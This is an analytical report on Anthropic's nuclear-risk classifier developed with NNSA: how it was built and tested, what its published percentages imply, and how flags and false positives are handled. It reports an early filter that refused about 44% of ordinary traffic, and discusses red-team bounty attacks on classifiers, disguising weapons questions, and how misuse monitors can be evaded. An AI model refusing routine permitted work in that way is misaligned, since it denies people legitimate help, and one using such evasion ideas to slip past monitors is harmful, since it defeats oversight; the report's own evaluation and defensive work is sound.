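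The main objection is privacy, because the government would receive conversations from many people who had done nothing wrong. The company could send only the conversations that its own broad filter had flagged, but most of those would probably be innocent too. The labels could also reveal the criteria through the same kind of ten-message search, so NNSA would have to limit how many questions the company could submit. Cryptographic methods can in principle hide the conversation from NNSA and the criteria from the company, but they are still slow for large AI models and wouldn't stop anyone from working out the criteria from the labels.

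In one approach, the company would build its filter from published rules and give NNSA a copy. NNSA would run the filter on secret test questions and return a score, which reveals very little about them.

The government has used hidden questions in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Scale keeps the questions away from AI models because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test without learning the subject. It tested about 30 models and found that they answered most questions, even when they identified them as dual-use. A nuclear test should therefore score the filter's label and the chatbot's answer separately, because a correct label doesn't help if the chatbot answers anyway.

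From a score, the company can learn that its filter has failed but not where. If NNSA explains the failures, it must again decide what it can safely share. Outsiders also have to trust an agency that writes the questions and marks the answers in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a classified test of AI hacking abilities, for which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centers with secure facilities act as independent assessors. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are such centers and have the right nuclear expertise. But the Energy Department's laboratories helped develop Anthropic's classifier, and a laboratory that took part could not assess it independently.

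A company that based its filter only on published rules could show its criteria to anyone and invite corrections. But the filter would have the same gaps as those rules, including their fairly relaxed treatment of reprocessing. Outside experts could fix some of these gaps using published history. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, in which nobody attributes remarks to individuals. Their recommendation concerns the security of facilities and materials, but similar meetings could improve a filter's public criteria. People would speak more candidly without attribution, but an auditor would find it harder to trace where a rule came from.

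The most promising arrangement is probably for officials to give the company a specific, shareable list for building the filter, then run a secret test that was not derived from the list. The test might reveal what officials had left out. NNSA's review of Anthropic's synthetic prompts was a step in this direction, but those prompts were based on NNSA's shareable examples, so they may have had the same gaps as the list.

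### Whether other companies have adopted the list

In August 2025, Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. By early December 2026, no other developer appeared to have announced doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little on the subject. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but reports no adoption by other members. It lists evaluations that avoid sensitive or classified information as future work. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists one news item, the Axios article from August 2025. The lack of publications is only weak evidence that nobody has taken up the approach. The Forum publishes on nuclear topics only after expert review, because a publication could spread dangerous information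 or attract the wrong people's attention. A company could also be using the indicators without saying so.

Anthropic can explain to a competitor how it wrote synthetic prompts, but the list of indicators is a controlled government document, and NNSA presumably decides who may receive it. If so, any other company that wanted the list would need its own arrangement with the agency.

NNSA seems to have wanted to work with more than one developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agency's 2025 budget was meant to expand red teaming for "a wide range" of open-source and industry AI. The agency also has close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network open to researchers at all NNSA laboratories. Venado could be a convenient place to test those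 models for nuclear risk, but the announcement was about using them for research. When OpenAI described how government bodies had tested its safeguards, it wrote about biology and the security of AI agents.

The Energy Department also has formal ties with most of the large developers. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as partners in the Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to scientific research. NNSA could easily offer the indicators to all five.

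### Who tests models for nuclear risk in 2026

The Commerce Department's testing center has become the main contact between AI companies and the US government. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part.

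Developers often remove some or all of a model's safeguards before giving it to the center. This is a sensible way to test what the model knows, but it cannot show whether a filter works. A nuclear classifier would need a separate test with the safeguards on.

According to its page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Nuclear weapons are not among these stated priorities, but the center coordinates with other agencies, including the Energy Department. It is also seeking comments until February 22, 2027, on a NIST draft about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do. The final version might help NNSA design tests of AI models for nuclear risks, even if it doesn't mention weapons.

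NNSA still plans to evaluate models. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, it requests money to develop and keep experts who can make timely evaluations of frontier models' knowledge of nuclear and radiological subjects "at appropriate classification levels." The request does not report completed tests. The agency also sought money from a federal program that upgrades government computers. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's summary, *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the agency said that its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats." Delays are a serious problem because companies release new models every few months, and a slow evaluation may describe a model that most people have stopped using.

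Outsiders cannot easily tell how testing AI models for nuclear risks fits into the government's wider plans. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on it in September.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The partnership with NNSA ran into political trouble unrelated to the classifier in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out.

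The instruction covered all agencies, including NNSA. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." The six months ended in late August. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review, so it is unclear whether their joint work continued, paused or ended.

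The Pentagon's own measure is narrower. On March 4 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which will keep the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation does not directly cover NNSA, which belongs to the Energy Department, but NNSA's laboratories also work for the Pentagon and might have to keep Claude out of those projects. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

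The classifier would have kept running even after a complete break, because Anthropic runs it on its own traffic and already has the list. The damage would come later, because the indicators drew on tests of models from 2024 and Claude has become far more capable since then. If NNSA can no longer run new versions of Claude, its experts cannot check whether those models offer kinds of help that the list does not cover. The Energy Department could reasonably distinguish testing a model for danger from using it for office work and exempt the tests from the ban, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

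## How the nuclear classifier was built and tested

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that its nuclear classifier had flagged 94.8% of the weapons queries in a test and none of the benign ones. All the test prompts were synthetic, and probably fewer than 100 of them were benign. The results are good evidence that the classifier can separate obvious cases, but much weaker evidence that it would avoid flagging a reactor engineer's questions.

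### From indicators to labels

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams had to turn NNSA's list of indicators into a form an AI system could use to label conversations. If one entry were "submarine reactors," for example, they would have to decide whether a passing mention counts and how much technical detail makes a conversation concerning.

The teams also needed test prompts with known labels, so Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate some prompts meant to be concerning and others meant to be benign. NNSA checked the classifier's scores for these prompts, then Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

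Suppose the classifier flagged a benign prompt about why operators make a reactor supercritical. NNSA would confirm that the prompt was harmless, and Anthropic might add an instruction that ordinary reactor operation is benign. In the next round, the teams would check that the classifier no longer flagged the prompt but still caught the concerning ones, because a user could disguise a weapons question as one about reactor operation.

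NNSA's check matters because generated prompts can have the wrong labels. A language model asked for a concerning prompt may write a harmless one that sounds alarming, and Anthropic's engineers, who are not weapons experts, might not notice.

Anthropic has not explained whether the classifier is prompted or fine-tuned. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions along with each conversation and replies with a label. Engineers can change its behavior in minutes by editing the instructions. A fine-tuned classifier is a model that engineers have trained on many labeled examples until it can produce the labels without detailed instructions. It takes more work to build but is often cheaper to run, and engineers can correct a weakness by adding examples of it to the training data.

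### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic used fine-tuning for its broader filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method, which starts from a "constitution" of plain-language rules about allowed and forbidden content. The published constitution for chemical weapons forbids helping someone evade controls on restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry, batteries and the colors of fireworks.

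A language model without the usual safety training then writes questions and answers covering both sets of rules. Other programs translate these, rephrase them, or rewrite them using known tricks for getting past safeguards, so that the classifier learns to recognize the same request in many forms. Engineers train the classifier on these examples and a large pool of ordinary, harmless conversations.

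The rules about allowed content were very important. An early version of the classifier, built to be as hard to fool as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of allowed topics, adjusted the cutoffs and made the training data more varied. With the same weapons rules as before, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.7%. With narrower rules covering only chemical weapons, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Because they changed several things at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to the longer list alone, but they also found that adding a list of allowed topics could significantly improve a classifier's performance.

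*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, applies the same idea to a filter that anyone can download. Its example rules list "nuclear physics, reactor safety, and radiation medicine" as harmless and designing nuclear or radiological weapons as harmful. For each narrow harmful topic, the developers generated matching harmless prompts that use the same vocabulary for a different purpose. In their arson example, a fire investigator and an arsonist might both write about accelerants and ignition points. A nuclear pair might be a request to hide plutonium production from inspectors and an inspector's question about detecting it. A classifier that relied on the word "plutonium" would get one of the two wrong, so training on such pairs pushes it to use other cues.

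HaloGuard's example rules are easy to apply to a homework question about fission or a request for a bomb design, but harder to apply to a detailed question about enrichment or reprocessing, which is neither reactor safety nor weapon design. The full set of rules has 2,940 subcategories and may cover such questions. If it doesn't, what counts as weapons-relevant in the training examples depends on the language model that writes them, which has no access to the classification guides. HaloGuard also allows only a narrow range of topics neighboring nuclear weapons, because its developers consider the subject too dangerous for leniency. This could cause many false alarms for engineers whose ordinary work is close to the boundary.

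NNSA's indicators could become the forbidden half of a nuclear constitution, and the Energy Department's published list of subjects presumed unclassified could supply much of the allowed half. Outsiders could read the allowed half and point out omissions. The main drawback is that each example generated from the indicators could reveal a little of the controlled list, so the company would have far more material to protect.

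Anthropic described only hundreds of prompts for its nuclear classifier, while HaloGuard's data set contains about 1.26 million. The nuclear classifier was therefore probably either a prompted model or a model fine-tuned on more data than Anthropic mentioned.

### What the published percentages imply

According to Anthropic's announcement, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that there were more than 300 prompts. These figures are enough to estimate how many prompts of each kind the test contained.

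With no false positives, every error was a missed concerning prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole test. If s is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

s × 5.2% = 3.8%, so s = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Rounding in the published percentages allows anything from about 71% to 75%. One set of whole numbers that fits is 316 prompts, as follows.

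| Reconstructed counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 219 | 97 | 316 |

These counts reproduce the published results, since 219 of 231 is 94.8% and 304 correct labels out of 316 is 96.2%. They also match the caption of Anthropic's results chart, which describes correct labels for all the benign exchanges and almost 95% of the harmful ones. Totals of 312 to 319 prompts with 12 misses, or 338 to 346 with 13, would also fit, but the conclusions below would barely change.

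The accuracy figure depends heavily on this mix. A program that flagged everything would have scored 73%. If only a tenth of the prompts had been concerning, the same classifier with the same detection rate and no false positives would have scored 99.5%. The detection and false positive rates are more useful because they do not depend on how many prompts of each kind the testers included.

The mix of prompts also made the test better at measuring misses than false alarms. Concerning prompts outnumbered benign ones by almost three to one, whereas nearly all conversations in real use are benign. That was reasonable if Anthropic and NNSA mainly wanted to find gaps in the classifier's coverage, but a test designed to protect students and engineers from false alarms would have reversed the proportions.

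The seriousness of the 12 misses depends on what they had in common, which Anthropic's announcement does not describe. If the misses were random, at a rate of 5.2%, a user who sent five separate concerning messages would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding a flag on all five. If they all came from one weakness, such as a topic that the indicators left out, a user who asked about that topic might never be flagged.

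### How much a test of this size can show

A classifier that correctly passes all 85 benign prompts in a test may still wrongly flag others. If it wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, it would have about a 43% chance of making no errors on the test. In the earlier example of a million conversations, almost every flag was wrong at that 1% rate.

Statisticians usually ask how high the true rate could be before a perfect score would become surprising. If the false positive rate is F, the chance of no errors in 85 independent prompts is (1 − F)^85. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

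F = 1 − 0.05^(1/85) ≈ 3.5%

The reconstructed result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 3.5%. Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning." The evidence for each of those groups is weaker. If the 85 prompts were split equally, each group would have about 28, and finding no false positives in 28 prompts is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. The classifier later flagged some harmless conversations in real use.

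The detection rate is estimated more precisely because the number of concerning prompts was larger. The classifier detected 219 of 231, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%, or a miss rate of about 3% to 9%.

These ranges are valid only if each prompt is an independent random sample of the conversations the classifier is meant to judge. Prompts generated from a small set of examples are not independent, because many will be variations on the same question. Suppose the 85 benign prompts came from 17 examples, with five near-identical versions of each. If the classifier always treated the five versions alike, the test would contain only 17 independent results, and the upper limit on the false positive rate would rise from 3.5% to about 16%. Anthropic hasn't published how many examples NNSA supplied or how much the generated prompts differed from those examples.

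Repeated cycles of testing and refinement can also inflate a classifier's score. If engineers correct a classifier's mistakes and retest it on the same prompts, its score will rise even if it has only learned to handle those prompts. Developers normally avoid this by reserving some prompts for a final test. Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, but Axios's brief description seems to confuse the prompts with NNSA's list of indicators. Anthropic describes testing, feedback and refinement but doesn't make clear whether the final percentages came from fresh prompts. If they didn't, the classifier's real detection rate may be below 91%, the bottom of the confidence interval.

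### What clear-cut prompts cannot test

A larger set of similar prompts would narrow the statistical ranges but would not make the test more realistic. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges" and that real conversations were more complex. Clear examples help check whether a classifier works at all, but most of its mistakes are likely to involve questions on which a weapons expert would also hesitate.

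Suppose a fifth of benign nuclear conversations are borderline, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those but none of the others. Its overall false positive rate would be 2%. A test with only clear examples would show a rate of zero, no matter how many prompts it contained.

*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that free-form synthetic prompts are often too clean and uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it will be with real users. If the concerning prompts in a test are all direct and technical while the benign ones are chatty, a classifier can score well by relying on tone. It would then flag a plant engineer's terse question and pass a friendly one from someone planning a weapons program.

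A classifier's error rate can also vary widely by language. In a multilingual test, the smaller of HaloGuard's two models wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, far more than in English. The developers think the main cause was too little training data in those languages. Anthropic did not report which languages its nuclear prompts used. If they were all in English, the test could not have shown whether the classifier would label the same question differently in Hindi or Korean.

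Single prompts cannot test whether a classifier detects a pattern that builds up over a long conversation. Ordinary prompts also cannot measure how well it detects what users want when they deliberately disguise it. Someone seriously interested in a weapon would have more reason to hide that interest than the author of a clear-cut test prompt.

### What a stronger test would include

The most valuable addition would be many more benign prompts, written by the people a filter is most likely to flag by mistake, such as reactor engineers, medical physicists and arms-control analysts, and drawn from their own work. Developers would not see these prompts until they had finished adjusting the classifier. If the classifier flagged none of them, about 300 independent prompts would be enough to rule out a false positive rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000, and above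 0.01% about 30,000.

A test for very low rates has to use real conversations, because experts are unlikely to write 30,000 questions. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical weapons filter on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's website and published 95% confidence intervals with the results. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A company can run such a test on its own computers and publish only the counts, without showing users' conversations to NNSA.

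Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a newer filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the cutoffs of its earlier versions so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They then ran the final version for a month on Claude's traffic in a "shadow deployment," in which a filter labels live requests without affecting the answers. It flagged 0.05% of requests, so false positives made up at most about 0.05% of all requests.

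That is far stronger evidence than 85 synthetic prompts, but it mostly concerns other subjects. Hypothetically, if one request in a thousand was a benign nuclear question and the filter wrongly flagged a tenth of those, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. The filter could therefore wrongly flag nuclear engineers' questions often without noticeably changing the average. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false positives were more noticeable among chemistry questions than in general traffic.

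A test should therefore report false positives on difficult benign questions separately from those on random traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's Gemini models, measures false positives on short prompts that tend to set off filters, and separately on long samples of random traffic that the developers did not use for training or adjustment. A nuclear version could divide the difficult questions into reactors, enrichment, reprocessing, medicine and policy, because a filter that did well on average might still be unusable for one of those groups.

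The half of the test that covers concerning content needs people who are trying to beat the classifier. Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 automated attempts to get around their chemical weapons filter, using methods that were absent from its training data. Claude refused over 95% of such attempts with the filter and only 14% without it. The difference shows how much protection the filter added to the model's own tendency to refuse. Sharma and colleagues had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter version, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of their test questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours, although some people extracted part of the forbidden information. NNSA could run a similar exercise for nuclear questions with cleared experts in a secure environment.

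Deciding on the correct labels would be harder than for Anthropic's clear-cut prompts. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the labels in public safety tests, and concluded that 51.5% of the labels were wrong and another 2.9% of the cases were too ambiguous to settle. These figures probably make the classifier look better than it is, because the developers judged the disputes by their own rules and did not recheck labels that the classifier agreed with. Still, they show how much a reported error rate can depend on who assigns the labels. In a nuclear test, at least two experts could label each prompt without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's score. The published results could include how often the experts disagreed, since no classifier can match both experts on those prompts.

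NNSA and the company could publish most of the results without publishing the concerning prompts. The counts for each subject and language, and the error rates at several cutoffs, would reveal little about the indicators. The benign prompts need more care. A question about hospital scans is safe to release, but a set of questions that experts had judged to be just on the safe side of the boundary would help a reader locate it. NNSA could release the easier questions and keep those closest to the boundary for testing other companies' classifiers. Companies could use the released questions to compare their nuclear filters.

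## What happens when the classifier meets real users

Anthropic was already running its nuclear classifier on real conversations with Claude when it announced the classifier in August 2025. Those conversations had triggered a kind of false alarm that never appeared in the synthetic test. Anthropic wrote that the classifier still performed well but published no live error rates, so outsiders can judge it only by a handful of observations.

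### What Anthropic saw in live traffic

Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards, "monitoring a percentage of Claude traffic." It didn't disclose the percentage or how it chose the conversations, both of which affect how much the classifier can catch. If Anthropic monitored a random 10% of conversations, and the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning ones among them, as it did in the synthetic test, it would flag about 9.5% of all concerning conversations. Someone who had 20 concerning conversations would still have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if the misses were random. But if Anthropic instead monitored a random 10% of accounts, that person would have a 90% chance of never being monitored.

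The false alarms came during what Anthropic called "recent events in the Middle East," probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. People trying to understand the news presumably began asking what 60% enrichment means and how long Iran would need to build a bomb. A classifier might flag these questions because they are about a weapons program.

These flags show that the live false positive rate was above zero, but not how high it was, because Anthropic gave neither the number of false flags nor the number of benign nuclear conversations. Ten false flags would be an excellent result in a million benign conversations but would make the classifier useless for most purposes if they came from only a hundred. The flags also suggest that a rate measured in a quiet month may not hold in the next one, because the news changes what people ask.

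Anthropic corrected the errors with hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes individual conversations and then summarizes the summaries to reveal patterns across many users. A question about Iran's enriched uranium may look odd on its own, but it is obviously about current events when seen alongside many similar questions from the same week.

This method should work best when many similar conversations are falsely flagged at once. Grouping may do little to clear a reactor engineer's unusual question about plutonium, because there are no similar conversations to group it with. A person seeking a weapon who asked about enrichment while it was in the news might also be mistaken for a newspaper reader, and Anthropic did not report whether the summaries ever cleared a conversation that was correctly flagged. The company also decided on its own which conversations were benign.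 Its staff can judge a chat about airstrikes, but they would be less reliable on a technical question about reprocessing, and their duty to protect users' data presumably limited what they could show NNSA's experts.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. In one respect this is better evidence than the synthetic test, because people who don't know about a classifier cannot tailor their prompts to it. But prompts written to be concerning may have been as clear-cut as the synthetic ones. Anthropic did not say how many of the red teamers' nuclear prompts the classifier missed. It could probably find out by comparing the red teamers' records with the classifier's flags, and a few such exercises would give a rough live detection rate.

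The only correct flags that Anthropic described were on the red teamers' prompts. It reported no real user who wanted a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include conventional weapons and biological misuse but not nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that nobody tried, because the company chose the most notable and novel cases and might well leave a nuclear case to the authorities.

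### How many flags would be right

An example shows why the missing false positive rate matters. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are truly concerning. At the 94.8% detection rate from Anthropic's test, the classifier would flag about 95 of them. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would also flag 999 of the 99,900 benign conversations, so its precision would be about 9%. All of the assumed numbers except the detection rate are illustrative.

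If a second review kept 98% of the correct flags and dropped 95% of the false ones (these rates are also invented), it would leave about 93 correct flags and 50 false ones, raising precision to about 65%.

| False positive rate of the classifier | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Precision after second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 95 | about 3,500 | about 3% | about 35% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | about 9% | about 65% |
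| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% | about 95% |

The top row uses the highest false-positive rate consistent with the synthetic test's perfect score on benign prompts. A classifier could therefore get that score whether its flags with real users would be nearly all wrong or mostly right.

A burst of news can also lower precision even if the classifier has not changed. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% and a war brings ten times as many nuclear conversations, but the number of concerning ones stays at 100. False flags would rise from about 100 to 1,000, and precision would fall from 49% to 9%. In practice, precision would probably fall further, because questions about a war over nuclear sites are harder to classify than questions about X-rays.

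The number of concerning conversations, 100, is the least certain figure in the example. If only 10 of the 100,000 conversations were concerning, a 1% false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%, or 16% after the second review. Anthropic can count its nuclear conversations, which it wrote are rare, but it cannot directly count the concerning ones it built the classifier to find.

Misses are even harder to measure. In the example, about 5 of the roughly 99,000 conversations that the classifier did not flag are misses. If experts read 1,000 of these unflagged conversations at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding a miss. A company would do better to read conversations that scored just below the cutoff, or to run a different detection method on the same traffic and study the conversations where the two methods disagree.

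Anthropic has since introduced a method that could serve this purpose. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe adding a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's answers, telling the model to assess the conversation. Claude replies with a few words on whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

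On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures cover misuse of all kinds and measure agreement with another classifier, so a topic that both overlooked would not count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is a good reason not to rely on any single classifier, including a nuclear one. The measured false positive rate also makes the 1% in the example look realistic for a first check that uses little compute.

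### Reviewing flags a second time

The second review can be slower and more careful than the first because it covers far fewer conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 1,100 out of 100,000 conversations would reach it. A company could use a larger model for those, give it the user's earlier conversations, and send doubtful cases to a specialist.

A second review cannot catch conversations that the first classifier missed. In the example, the classifier misses about 5 of 100 concerning conversations and the second review wrongly drops about 2 more, so together they miss about 7. This favors a sensitive first classifier that raises many false alarms, followed by a strict second one. The newer weapons filter that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested on Claude similarly runs a check that needs little compute on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on exchanges that look suspicious.

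The 65% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the second review catches 95% of the first classifier's mistakes. If both stages are language models working from the same list of nuclear risk indicators, they may make the same mistakes. An overly broad entry, such as the hypothetical "submarine reactors," would cause errors in both. If the second review dropped only half of the false flags, precision would rise from 9% to just 16%. New information about the conversation is therefore more useful than a second review of the same text, which may be why summarizing conversations together worked for the news questions.

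### Matching the response to the odds

A company should choose its response to a flag partly by asking how many innocent people it would affect for each concerning conversation it caught. Let P be the precision, B the benefit of acting on a concerning conversation, and C the cost of doing the same to a benign one. Acting is worthwhile when:

P × B > (1 − P) × C, or B / C > (1 − P) / P

At a precision of 9%, the right-hand side is about 10.5, so the company would have to think that stopping one concerning conversation was worth imposing the same response on ten or eleven innocent users. At a precision of 65%, it is about 0.5. The calculation leaves out some factors, such as that some concerning conversations are far more dangerous than others, but it explains why a flag may justify one response and not another.

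Logging affects users so little that even the 3% precision in the table's top row could be good enough. Human review is more intrusive, and it is limited mainly by reviewers' time. At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing the 1,094 flags in the 1% case would take about 180 hours. An automated second review would cut that to about 24 hours, but many of the remaining cases would need reviewers who know nuclear engineering, and such reviewers are scarce.

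Fallback is a moderate response. Most students would get a good answer about fission from a weaker model, although an engineer with a difficult simulation problem might not. A company could reasonably use fallback when many of its flags are wrong. But fallback protects against misuse, including for nuclear questions, only if the weaker model knows too little to give dangerous help or has filters of its own. When Fable 5 falls back on a biology question, for example, the weaker model still has Anthropic's standard filters against chemical and biological weapons.

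Refusal requires better odds, and even 49% is poor for ordinary engineering questions. A company could use several cutoffs, refusing only the highest-scoring requests and using fallback or logging for the rest. It could also refuse a narrow class of requests, such as those for weapon design details, which few legitimate users need a public chatbot to answer.

Closing an account is harsher still, and a second flag is not enough to justify it, because a classifier's errors on the same user are not independent. An engineer who works on plutonium fuel asks about it every day, and a classifier that misreads one of those questions will probably misread the next. If errors were independent, two flags on separate conversations would imply about a 90% chance that the user is a real concern, assuming one account in a thousand is concerning and the classifier has a 1% false positive rate, but correlated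 errors make that chance lower. Before closing an account, a company should have a person read the conversations and, if possible, ask the user to explain them.

The horror of a nuclear explosion does not by itself justify refusing at almost any precision, because B is the harm multiplied by the chance that this particular answer would help to cause it. For most flagged questions that chance is tiny, even if the user's intentions are bad, so innocent users still count in the formula. The judge in the *Progressive* case also had to weigh a terrible harm against the chance of contributing to it.

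Timing matters as well as precision. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published in May when it tightened its safeguards for the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that offline monitors, which read conversations afterward, perform better than real-time filters because they can use more computing power and take longer, but they cannot intervene right away. Anthropic also wrote that it worries most about repeated assistance with long, failure-prone processes. If nuclear weapons work fits that description, a monitor that identifies a user in the first week might still interrupt most of the project. But the user could return under another name, and even a single answer received before detection could have resolved a crucial doubt.

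Monitoring also requires access to the conversations. Anthropic has arrangements with some business customers to retain none of their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company had begun a public trial of a system for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. A nuclear fuel company might find this easier to accept than sending its engineers' questions to Anthropic for review.

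### Whether Claude blocks nuclear answers

Anthropic's announcement of Claude's nuclear classifier described monitoring, but press reports in 2025 gave the impression that the classifier stopped dangerous conversations. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* described a tool that "detects and blocks" them, and Exchange Monitor wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block them. The confusion probably came from Anthropic's statement, repeated by Axios, that the classifier could identify concerning questions in real time, which a classifier can do without blocking the answer.

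Anthropic did block some answers in real time by then, but the filters it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic was considering whether to extend them to other weapons of mass destruction.

By June 2026 the filters covered chemical weapons too. That month Anthropic (2026) described additional classifiers in the system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the model's release. They look for four kinds of request:

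- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model;
- work that would speed up the development of frontier AI.

Business Insider's launch coverage, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, named the first three. Neither list includes nuclear questions.

When one of these classifiers flags a request in Claude's apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal with a category label by default, but can choose automatic fallback instead. Anthropic wrote that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. According to Business Insider, more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no fallback. That figure doesn't separate correct flags from false ones, and readers can infer little from it about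 what happened to users in the affected fields.

The later documents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes real-time filters for chemical and biological weapons and extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, but its table of contents has no section on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's October summaries (2026) of its Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models describe automatic filters against help with chemical and biological weapons but mention no nuclear filter.

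Anthropic has also renamed its risk thresholds. In 2025 its threshold for stricter safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The thresholds in its 2026 system cards cover only chemical and biological weapons. This does not mean the company stopped considering nuclear risk. In December 2025 it wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with a California law, covers how it assesses and reduces nuclear and radiological threats. Some of that assessment may take place with NNSA, and those results would be secret.

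Anthropic most likely monitors some nuclear conversations but has no dedicated nuclear filter that blocks answers. The evidence doesn't prove this, because a company might keep a nuclear filter secret to avoid inviting attacks on it. Anthropic also has the technology for one, since the filter in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' shadow deployment covered nuclear weapons.

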